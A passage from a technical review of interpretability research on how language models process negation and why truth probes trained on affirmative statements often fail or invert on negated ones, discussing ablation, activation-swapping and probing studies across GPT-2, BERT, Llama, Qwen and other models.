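They then disabled attention at every layer from a chosen point to the end of the model. With the best starting point, negated accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, as the last column of the table shows. That point was always in the second half of the model, where disabling attention left accuracy on affirmative prompts close to normal. The gain may be slightly inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the starting point using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. Even so, about a third of the answers were still wrong, so late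 attention can't be the only problem.

Evidence from OLMo-2 suggests that the models were not just guessing, even though their accuracy was near 50%. OLMo-2's developers released copies of the model from different stages of pretraining, and these show that accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on and then partly recovered. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the early model must have been systematically favouring the associated word. All six models were base models, and the balance may change with further training, since Laubrock found that post-training corrected the answers to negated statements in models that had got them wrong.

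### The negated concept remains in the activations

Whichever mechanism a model uses, it has to represent "amphibian" to process "not an amphibian". In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report that an instruction like "do not mention X" made most of the nine open models they tested more likely to output X, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. By disabling attention heads one at a time, they found that about 30% of the heads lower the probability of the forbidden word and 27% raise it. The strongest heads of both types were in the middle layers.

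But mentioning a word tends to make it more likely to appear again, whether or not it is negated. Mann and colleagues compared the instruction with the same instruction followed by a long distracting text, and with a text without the instruction. The first comparison puts X farther back in the text and the second removes the instruction that named it, so neither can separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of having just read X.

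*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measures how well a concept can be recovered from a model's activations when the prompt mentions it normally, tells the model to suppress it, or leaves it out. Recovery was best after a normal mention, somewhat worse after an instruction to suppress the concept, and far worse when the concept was absent. If concepts also remain recoverable in ordinary negated statements, a probe that responds to word association will still detect the association between "Paris" and "France" in the activations for "Paris is not in France".

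### A disputed circuit in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for individual attention heads that handle negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and compared the probability of the same next word after each:

score = log P(word | affirmative) − log P(word | negated)

A model that processes "not" correctly should make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which gives a positive score. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure. GPT-2 had positive scores for every pair in the template about capitals, so they report a failure rate of 100%, though for true facts this would be closer to a success rate.

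The problem also affects how we should read Al Mofael and colleagues' interventions. They copied activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one and found the largest effects in layers 4 to 6, especially in two heads. Switching off the most influential heads while the model read the negated sentence raised the score, which they interpret as damage to the model's handling of negation. Since only the negated sentence was affected, a higher score means the affirmative answer became less likely after "not". On that reading, the heads had been keeping that answer likely, as Zhou and colleagues' shortcut heads do. Al Mofael and colleagues themselves suggest that the heads may be biased towards affirmative facts.

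That explanation also has a problem. If the heads carried a signal favouring the affirmative answer, inserting their activations from the affirmative sentence should have lowered the score, but it raised the score further. On an outside benchmark, switching off the heads lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, rather than raising it. It is therefore unclear what these heads do. Their location is more informative, since layers 4 to 6 of 12 are at roughly the same relative depth as layer 14 of 32 in Llama.

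### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Switching off part of a model can show that the part matters, but not what information it holds. Copying an activation from one prompt to another can reveal more, as when Marks and Tegmark replaced Chicago's activations with Toronto's. An interchange intervention uses this kind of copying to test a precise prediction. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that would solve the task and guess which activation stores one of its variables. They then run the model on a base input, but replace that activation with the one from a source input. If the guess is right, the model should give the same answer as the algorithm does when it runs on the base input with that variable set to its value from the source input.

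Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, developed this test on negation. Their task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. "The children are holding flowers" implies that they are holding plants, while "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers. Negation reverses the direction of the inference. The algorithm therefore has two steps:

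1. Find which of the two words is more general.
2. Reverse the result if the sentences contain "not".

BERT didn't follow this algorithm at first. After training on a standard inference dataset, it scored 94.4% on affirmative pairs and 2.2% on negated ones, so "not" had almost no effect on its predictions. That dataset contained only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences. Further training on negated pairs raised the score on them to 90.0%, even though the test used different nouns from the training set.

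To test whether BERT now used the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues took the activation that might store the relation between the two words and replaced its value on a base input with its value on a source input. Suppose the base input goes from "not holding plants" to "not holding flowers". The first word is more general, so the second sentence follows. The source input goes from "pugs" to "dogs", where the first word is more specific. If the swapped activation stores this relation, BERT should treat the first word of the base input as the more specific one. The "not" still reverses the inference, so BERT should answer that the second sentence doesn't follow.

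Geiger and colleagues chose one promising location, the second sentence's changed word at layer 3, and tested swaps there on all of the roughly 7 million pairs of base and source inputs. BERT behaved like the algorithm throughout four subsets of the data, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had changed its answers at random, even one subset of more than 20 examples would have been extremely unlikely. But the largest subset covers less than 4% of the 2,678 examples in the full dataset. They reasonably describe BERT as only "partially" using the algorithm. They also note that BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs, which a test of one location would miss.

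The probes in the same study gave much more positive results, reading the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 locations that Geiger and colleagues considered.

### Negation as multiplication

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, applied the idea to newer models without changing the models' weights. Each prompt contains one or more assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim. The model must answer that the claim is true, false or unknown, given the assumptions. Doan and colleagues propose that models do this by working out two things: whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim, and whether their polarities agree. With a single assumption, the formula is:

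y = g(m · pᵢ · p_c)

The matching variable m is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The polarities of the assumption (pᵢ) and the claim (p_c) are +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The function g turns +1 into "true", −1 into "false" and 0 into "unknown". If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", three possible claims work out as follows:

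| Claim | m | pᵢ | p_c | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |
| John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | unknown |

The product pᵢ · p_c is the relative polarity, which is +1 when the two polarities agree. It has the same form as the product B × P that gives the truth of the Paris statements, but here the facts come from the prompt instead of the model's memory.

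The construction mechanism doesn't explain how a model could solve this task. "Not gas" suggests "solid", but "did not visit PlaceA" doesn't suggest any particular alternative, and the model wouldn't need one to answer. Transformers may well use different mechanisms for completing a negated description and for judging a negated claim. Belief probes depend mainly on the model's ability to judge negated claims.

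Doan and colleagues tested seven models, and only three could do the task reliably. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, answered "true" to nearly everything. The researchers studied two of the three reliable models in detail, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, and the behaviour of both fitted the formula well. When the prompt contained three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the matching one shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

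### Where the models keep each variable

Geiger and colleagues swapped whole activations, which can carry much more than the variable of interest. Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search to swap only part of each activation. This method learns a set of directions (64 in this case) such that replacing the base activation's component along them changes the answer as the formula predicts. They learned the directions on one set of events and tested them on another.

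If the source's answer is "false" and a swap changes the base's answer to "false", the swap may have copied the answer rather than the claim's polarity. Doan and colleagues included cases in which copying the answer would give the wrong result. For example, if the assumption and the claim are both affirmative in the base input and both negated in the source, the answer to each input is "true". Copying only the claim's polarity into the base should change its answer to "false", because the base would then have an affirmative assumption and a negated claim.

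The table shows the percentage of swaps after which the models gave the predicted answer. Each figure is the lowest score across the controls, so failing a single control is enough to make it low. The swaps were at the end of the claim or at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

| Variable swapped | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, end of prompt | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of prompt |
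|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Matching | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

The separate polarities are fairly easy to isolate at the end of the claim but not at the end of the prompt, whereas relative polarity can be isolated almost perfectly in both places. We would expect this if the models first represent each polarity and then keep only the comparison. The order of layers in Qwen3-8B also fits, since swaps at the end of the claim worked best at layers 14 and 16 for the separate polarities and at layer 18 for relative polarity. This order may help explain why truth directions reverse for negated statements in some layers but not in others.

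Doan and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these directions. They replaced the component for relative polarity with one from a random example, which reduced accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same for 64 random directions.

Doan and colleagues learned the directions for relative polarity using only "did not", but these directions also worked for other kinds of negation. Swaps from "did not" sentences into sentences with "didn't", "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that" succeeded at least 98% of the time. "Failed to" is the most informative case because it contains no negation word, so the directions can't simply be detecting "not". The directions for the separate polarities were less reliable, scoring between 50% and 67% on "failed to".

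Natural text was harder. On 620 examples from MNLI, a standard collection of inference problems, swapping relative polarity at the end of the prompt shifted the preference between "true" and "false" in the predicted direction, or left it unchanged when no change was predicted, in 84% to 95% of cases. Phi-4 Mini answered only 55% of these examples correctly before the swap, so the swap had the predicted effect more often than the model answered correctly.

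### Relative polarity or a general verdict?

Under the formula, any assumption and claim have a relative polarity, even if they describe different events. For example, "John did not visit PlaceA" and "Emma opened ObjectB" have opposite polarities, although this doesn't affect the answer. If the 64 directions stored relative polarity, Doan and colleagues could copy it from such a mismatched pair into a matching one. The answer should then reverse if the copied value is the opposite of the original, and otherwise stay the same.

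The answer almost always reversed. When the mismatched source had the opposite relative polarity, the model reversed its answer in more than 99% of cases, as predicted. But when the source had the same relative polarity, the model kept its answer in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases, so the swap was evidently not transferring relative polarity.

The training procedure may be partly responsible. In the data Doan and colleagues used to learn the directions, every mismatched source had the opposite relative polarity, so directions that reversed the answer for any mismatched source would have fitted the data. They point out that a different set of directions might still transfer correctly. Another possibility is that the models calculate relative polarity only when the events match, since they don't need it otherwise.

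Another experiment somewhat supports the idea that matching and relative polarity work together. Doan and colleagues started with a mismatched pair, for which the answer is "unknown", and swapped in both variables, each from a separate source. The models then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 63% to 98% of cases, compared with at most 13% when only one variable was swapped. But the relative polarity again came from mismatched pairs, and given the failed transfer, we can't be sure what that component represented.

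This leaves only the matching pairs as clear evidence for relative polarity. In these pairs, the right answer is "true" exactly when the polarities agree, so a direction that stores "the polarities agree" would behave the same way as one that stores "the answer is true". No experiment on matching pairs alone can tell the two apart, though the controls do rule out the separate polarities and simple copying of the source's answer. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish relative polarity from an abstract true-or-false decision within these contexts.

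Swapping the same directions on problems without negation, such as whether a sum is correct, could test whether they store a general verdict or only the result of comparing polarities. If the swap still reversed the answer, they would store a general verdict, which is closer to what a belief probe is meant to find. If it had no effect, they would be specific to comparing polarities. Either result would still concern what follows from the prompt, and a model could correctly judge that a claim follows from "John did not visit PlaceA" without treating anything about John as a fact.

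## Do truth probes trained on affirmative statements work on negated ones?

Sometimes they do, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements may also classify negated ones no better than chance or almost exactly backwards, depending on the model, the layer and the statements.

### The first test

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that predicting text well requires a model to register whether a statement is true. For example, a text is more likely to mention a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false statements by swapping in another item's property, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34.

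Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine activations in ways a linear probe can't. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. It averaged 71% accuracy using activations from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model from Meta. OPT itself averaged only 54% when they gave it a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements. The classifier averaged up to 83% on LLaMA-2-7B.

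The statements contained few negations. Even the false scientific facts, which ChatGPT wrote as opposites of true ones, didn't always contain "not", as in "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30b, a 60-layer model, and tested it on negated versions of the facts and company statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

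| Test statements | Negations in training? | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | almost none | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | almost none | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | 550 about companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | almost none | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | almost none | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | some about facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

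About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Five of the six classifiers trained on almost no negations scored lower. But they didn't ignore "not" completely. A classifier that did would misclassify the negation of every affirmative statement it classified correctly, so it would score about 19% at layer 52, where the actual score was 37%.

In the runs with more negations, Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the classifiers on the affirmative versions of the test statements, but accuracy still reached only 53% to 63%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned something that merely coincides with truth in the training data. One possibility they suggest is the property of being true and containing no negation. A classifier that detected this property would call every negated statement false and score about 50%, so this doesn't explain the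 worst results. A classifier that scores 37% must tend to rate false negated statements above true ones, as it would if it responded to the truth of the base proposition or to word association.

The experiment is good evidence against these classifiers, but weaker evidence about what LLaMA-30b represents. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three layers, all near the end of the model, whereas the best layer Azaria and Mitchell tried in OPT was layer 20 of 32. The 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data. Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data may have made the classifiers less accurate, since a classifier that memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true could easily judge "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" to be true as well.

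### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark considered some of these statements confusing and wrote simpler ones. Their cities dataset has 1,496 statements, one true and one false for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China", for example, is not especially likely to be true. They negated these statements to make a second dataset, neg_cities, and made a similar pair from 354 statements about Spanish vocabulary. They also wrote 1,980 statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and another 1,980 with "smaller than" instead, which reverses the truth value without a negation.

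In layer 13 of the original LLaMA-13B, true and false statements separated clearly within each of these datasets, but not always along the same direction. The directions for cities and neg_cities were roughly at right angles, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite.

Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only separate features such as the size of a number or the association between a city and its country. It might represent truth differently for each type of statement. Or it might represent truth the same way for every type, alongside other features that match truth in some datasets and oppose it in others. They favour the last explanation, and a small calculation shows how it could produce right angles.

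Suppose that truth moves an activation a distance a along one direction, and word association moves it a distance b along a direction at right angles to the first. Word association matches truth in affirmative statements and opposes it in negated ones, so the average differences between true and false statements are:

affirmative: (a, b)

negated: (a, −b)

A probe that uses the affirmative difference as its direction separates true from false negated statements in proportion to the dot product of the two differences, a² − b². The probe transfers correctly if truth has the larger effect and ranks the negated statements backwards if association does. If the effects are equal, the two directions are at right angles and transfer is at chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives the average of the two differences, (a, 0), which has no association component.

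Results from training on both polarities fit this account. When Marks and Tegmark added neg_cities to the training data for LLaMA-2 models, accuracy on other datasets improved, mostly because the probes did better on negated vocabulary statements, which they classified with 96% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average accuracy on other datasets, although neither kind contains "not", so the benefit seems to come from breaking misleading correlations as well as from training on negation words.

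These accuracies are also easier to interpret than Levinstein and Herrmann's, because Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average activation before applying a probe. This removes any constant shift caused by "not", so if the probe fails, only its direction can be at fault. In practice, however, the subtraction requires a batch of statements whose polarity is already known.

### The mass-mean probe and its causal effects

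The 96% and 99% figures come from the difference-in-means method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. They argue that it can find a better direction than logistic regression. If an unrelated feature varies among the training statements and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to avoid interference from that feature. The tilt helps the probe classify similar statements but moves it away from the direction the model uses for truth.

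Mass-mean probing and logistic regression are closely related. Mass-mean probing scores an activation x as θ · x, where θ is the average true activation minus the average false one. Under simple assumptions, logistic regression approaches the direction Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around those two averages. The factor Σ⁻¹ corrects for interference. Marks and Tegmark include it when testing on the dataset they trained on, and leave it out when testing transfer to other datasets.

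They then tested how strongly each direction affects the model's answers. As in the earlier experiment, they added the direction to the activations of false vocabulary statements, but they also subtracted it from the activations of true ones. The table gives the share of the normal gap that these changes closed, using directions from mass-mean probes.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
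|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding negated city statements strengthened the effect in both models. Adding "smaller than" statements greatly weakened it in the 13B model, even though it made the probe more accurate on the vocabulary statements used for this test. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

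The probes in the bottom row make the results harder to interpret. They were trained to tell probable from improbable endings in ordinary text, without any truth labels, and they classified worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are opposed. Yet intervening with their directions turned false answers into true ones about as well as intervening with some of the truth directions. One likely reason is that Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative vocabulary statements, where truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95. On such statements, a plausibility direction could change the answers much as a truth direction would. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would separate the two, because making a statement like "'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" more plausible should often have the opposite effect from making it more true.

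### Does transfer depend on the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probe for a weakness of the model. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They used logistic regression, mass-mean, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between two classes) and a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

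| Models | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four probe types gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough when a model represents truth consistently, and that more capable models do so more often.

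The agreement between probe types supports the first half of this conclusion, but the success criterion is too weak to support much of the second. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, and a probe with no information would score above 0.5 on about half of the topics. If the topics were independent, it would succeed on at least four of six about a third of the time. As a control, Bao and colleagues trained the four probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and tested them on affirmative statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50, so two of the four exceeded 0.5 even though the model had learned nothing.

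With the trained weights, all four probes scored 1.0 on the same task. The comparison with random weights shows that the probes didn't create the separation. But a model with random weights lacks both word associations and any representation of truth, so the control doesn't show which of the two the probes detected.

The criterion also counts an AUROC of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0 as the same failure. On Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. Under the same assumption of independence, probes with no information would have only a 1 in 64 chance of doing so. This suggests that the probes' scores did carry information about the negated statements, but tended to rank false ones above true ones.

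It's also unclear whether capability made the difference. All eight models come from the Llama family, the newer ones differ from the older ones in more than size, and Bao and colleagues tested one layer in each. In one case, Marks and Tegmark found lower accuracy in a more capable model. Their mass-mean probe, trained on cities and tested on neg_cities, was 75% accurate in LLaMA-2-13B and 37% accurate in LLaMA-2-70B.

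### How much can wording alone explain?

A probe could also transfer, or fail to, because of patterns in the wording of the datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements without a language model, using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences. Garg calls the accuracy of these classifiers a floor. A probe has to beat it before its score is evidence that the model contributes anything.

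The floor was close to 50% on most individual datasets, such as cities (46%) and neg_cities (45%), but it was 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". The numbers in those statements run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true. A probe trained and tested on one of these two datasets could therefore succeed without comparing the numbers.

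Garg then compared the floor with the published mass-mean probes when the training and test statements differed. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities and neg_cities | negated vocabulary | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | vocabulary | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| cities | neg_cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
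| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

Wording can't explain the results in the top two rows. Garg expresses them as the share of the available improvement that the probe achieves:

(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

For negated vocabulary this gives 0.92 in the 13B model and 0.98 in the 70B. Beating the wording baseline shows only that the probes use knowledge from the model, which could include knowledge of which words go together. But word association can't explain the top row either, because a linear probe can't get truth by adding word association to a separate signal for "not", as the four Paris statements showed. The probes must have used something closer to the truth of the whole statement. That could still be whether people commonly believe the statement, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge they can't distinguish from truth on such simple statements.

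The results in the last row are very different. A classifier that has learned to label statements beginning with large numbers as true will get every "smaller than" statement wrong, so the 13B probe's 7% accuracy is what we'd expect if it mostly relied on the size of the numbers. The 70B probe's 55% is barely better than guessing, but far above the 0% that relying on wording alone would produce.

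The 35% for cities is due to memorisation. The classifier that Garg selected had memorised some of the city–country pairs in cities, and every pair in neg_cities also appears there with the opposite label. A linear classifier trained on the same text scored 47%, close to chance. A probe can therefore do worse than chance on negated statements just because it has memorised the affirmative versions. Bao and colleagues also trained and tested on the same facts, so memorisation may have lowered some of their scores, especially those of the neural network. Memorisation can't explain the worst of Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because those classifiers hadn't seen the affirmative versions of the test statements.

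Garg doesn't calculate the share of improvement when the floor is well below chance. A classifier that is wrong every time still separates the true test statements from the false ones, since reversing its answers would make them all correct.

### Transfer at chance and inverted transfer

The same reasoning applies to a probe with an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. The simplest interpretation is that the probe tracks whether the base proposition is true, or whether its words are associated with each other, and that "not" has little effect on the part of the activation the probe uses. Someone who knew which statements were negated could correct the probe by reversing its scores on those statements.

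An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, and reversing the score wouldn't help. The direction might be irrelevant to negated statements because the model represents their truth differently. Or it might combine truth and association in equal amounts, which cancel when "not" appears. The right angle between the directions for cities and neg_cities fits both explanations, since any two perpendicular directions of equal length can be written as the sum and the difference of two others. Comparing layers helps distinguish the explanations. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw the two directions start out opposed, turn until they were at right angles, and eventually align. A growing truth signal and a fading association would produce this sequence, whereas two unrelated truth features wouldn't be expected to start out opposed.

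Neither kind of failure shows that the model lacks a representation of truth for negated statements. Laubrock applied probes trained on simple affirmative statements to negated ones in two open base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, about two thirds of the way through their layers. The probes' d′, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones in standard deviations, was −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. These values would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.18 and 0.16 if the scores were normally distributed. Yet other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in both models at the same depth, so the information was present, but along a different direction from the one found with affirmative statements.

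One model can also show inverted transfer at some layers and successful transfer at others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Transfer became good in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues had tested the same model only at layer 13, shortly after the inverted range.

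## Why does the truth signal reverse under negation in some layers?

In early layers, the activation at the end of a statement mostly reflects whether the base proposition, without the "not", is true. The truth of the whole statement becomes the stronger signal in later layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements picks up both signals because they always agree when there is no "not". When the two signals disagree, as they do on negated statements, the stronger one determines how the probe ranks the statements.

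### Two signals in one activation

Bürger and colleagues express this idea as an equation in *Truth is Universal*:

activation = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is an average activation, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every statement. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, also separates them, but true and false statements switch sides along it when the statements are negated.

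For affirmative statements p is 1, so the last two terms add up to τ · (t_G + t_P), and true and false statements separate along t_G + t_P. For negated statements p is −1, and they separate along t_G − t_P. If a probe has learned the affirmative direction, the dot product of the two directions determines how it ranks negated statements:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The calculation is the same as in the previous section, with t_P in place of word association. The probe transfers to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and ranks them backwards if t_P is longer. The formula holds even if the two vectors aren't orthogonal (at right angles), because the cross terms cancel.

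The four Paris statements show both outcomes. With μ at zero and t_G at (1, 0), the two cases are a long t_P of (0, 1.5) and a short one of (0, 0.5). The probe's direction is t_G + t_P in each case.

| Statement | Activation, long t_P | Score | Activation, short t_P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| in Spain (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 |
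| not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| not in Spain (true) | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 |

With the long t_P, the probe is perfect on affirmative statements and has an AUROC of 0 on negated ones. With the short t_P, it ranks both kinds correctly, though the gap between true and false is smaller for negated statements. The first coordinate sorts all four statements correctly in both cases, but a probe can't learn to isolate it from affirmative statements alone, because p never varies among them.

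Logistic regression corrects for interference from other features, so a probe trained this way depends on how long each vector is relative to the scatter of activations along it. A short t_G can still influence the probe more than a longer vector does if other features cause little variation along t_G.

### Truth before negation is not the same as polarity

The product τ · p has a simple meaning. For "Paris is not in France", both τ and p are −1, so the product is +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". It is the truth of the base proposition, which the first section called B. We can therefore rewrite the equation:

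activation = μ + τ · t_G + B · t_P

On this reading, t_P carries a signal that Paris and France belong together, before the model applies the negation. The signal could reflect knowledge of where Paris is or mere word association. These are hard to distinguish using statements about where cities are, but common misconceptions could help. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, although the words are strongly associated. This statement should score high along t_P if the direction carries association, and low if it carries the truth of the base proposition.

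t_P differs from a polarity direction. It puts "in France" and "not in France" on the same side, while a polarity direction separates affirmative from negated statements and so groups "in France" with "in Spain". The two are easy to confuse. Poulis and colleagues define t_P correctly but then conclude that probes in early layers "primarily capture sentence polarity", and Vicidomini calls t_P the polarity direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't have learned polarity, because all its training examples have the same polarity. A probe that responded only to polarity would also give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUROC on them would be close to 0.5, not 0.

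Activations also contain polarity, so the equation should include a term for it. But with that term, the equation fits the averages for any single topic, whatever the model has learned. This is because we can write any four average activations, one for each kind of statement, exactly as an overall average plus three vectors, one multiplied by τ, one by B and one by p. The equation becomes a real hypothesis when we add that the same t_G and t_P work for many topics, and that t_G is long enough to be useful.

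### A classifier built on the general direction

With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, t_G is half the difference between the average true statement and the average false one. The base proposition cancels out, as word association did in the previous section.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea. It first estimates the truth direction by least squares, which finds the vectors that best fit the labelled activations. Logistic regression then finds a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. A final classifier uses an activation's projections on these two directions to decide whether the statement is true.

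The classifier's second direction is the polarity direction, not t_P. It lets the classifier correct for any constant amount that "not" adds to the truth score, like the 5 points added to the second invented probe's score in the first section.

The published abstract of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on both simple factual statements and more complex lies. The language model itself produces these lies, in 52 realistic scenarios, and the slides for the conference talk list the accuracy on them as 93.8% ± 1.5 points. A different version of the abstract on the conference's page reports 95% for simple statements but only 82% for the realistic lies. Accuracy on the realistic lies evidently depends much more on the details of the method or the test than accuracy on simple statements does.

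These accuracies are good evidence that a direction learned from simple affirmative and negated statements generalizes. They are weaker evidence for the explanation of inverted transfer, because a classifier could succeed with t_G whatever the length of t_P. Testing that explanation requires comparing the lengths of t_G and t_P in layers where transfer fails and in layers where it works.

### How the balance changes with depth

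Poulis and colleagues made this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which probes trained on affirmative statements inverted in layers 4 to 10. At each layer they measured the fraction of truth-related variance along each direction. This variance is roughly the variation in activations that goes with whether a statement is true or false. At layer 7, the fraction was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, both were about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G's share was larger and t_P's was shrinking.

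Variance grows with the square of length, so t_P was almost twice as long as t_G at layer 7. The formula then predicts inverted transfer at layer 7, transfer near chance around layer 12 and successful transfer later, which fits the AUROCs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measurements describe the same activations, and a probe trained on affirmative statements has to do badly on negated ones if t_P is much longer than t_G. The shares also show that t_G becomes more prominent and that t_P fades later. The AUROCs alone couldn't show this, because transfer would also have recovered if t_P had faded while t_G stayed weak.

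This order makes sense if the model first retrieves which country a city is in and then combines the result with "not". In the experiments described earlier on the base version of this model, attention in the middle layers was crucial for processing negated phrases. Those experiments used unfinished descriptions instead of complete statements, so the match in layer depth is only suggestive.

Poulis and colleagues go further and conclude that the model hasn't yet computed a truth direction in the early layers. This doesn't follow, because a share of 0.1 is small but not zero, and a probe can read a weak signal if little else varies along the same direction. Their probes trained and tested only on negated statements were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, but this doesn't show that the model had computed a truth direction, since such a probe could use t_P in reverse. A better test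 would train one probe on both polarities at layer 7. If it classified all four kinds of statement correctly, the model must already have combined the base proposition with the negation by that layer.

Choosing a layer by its accuracy on affirmative statements can mislead, because that accuracy was already nearly perfect in the early layers. Another common method picks the layer where true and false statements are farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so it doesn't identify a single best layer.

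### The same geometry in other models

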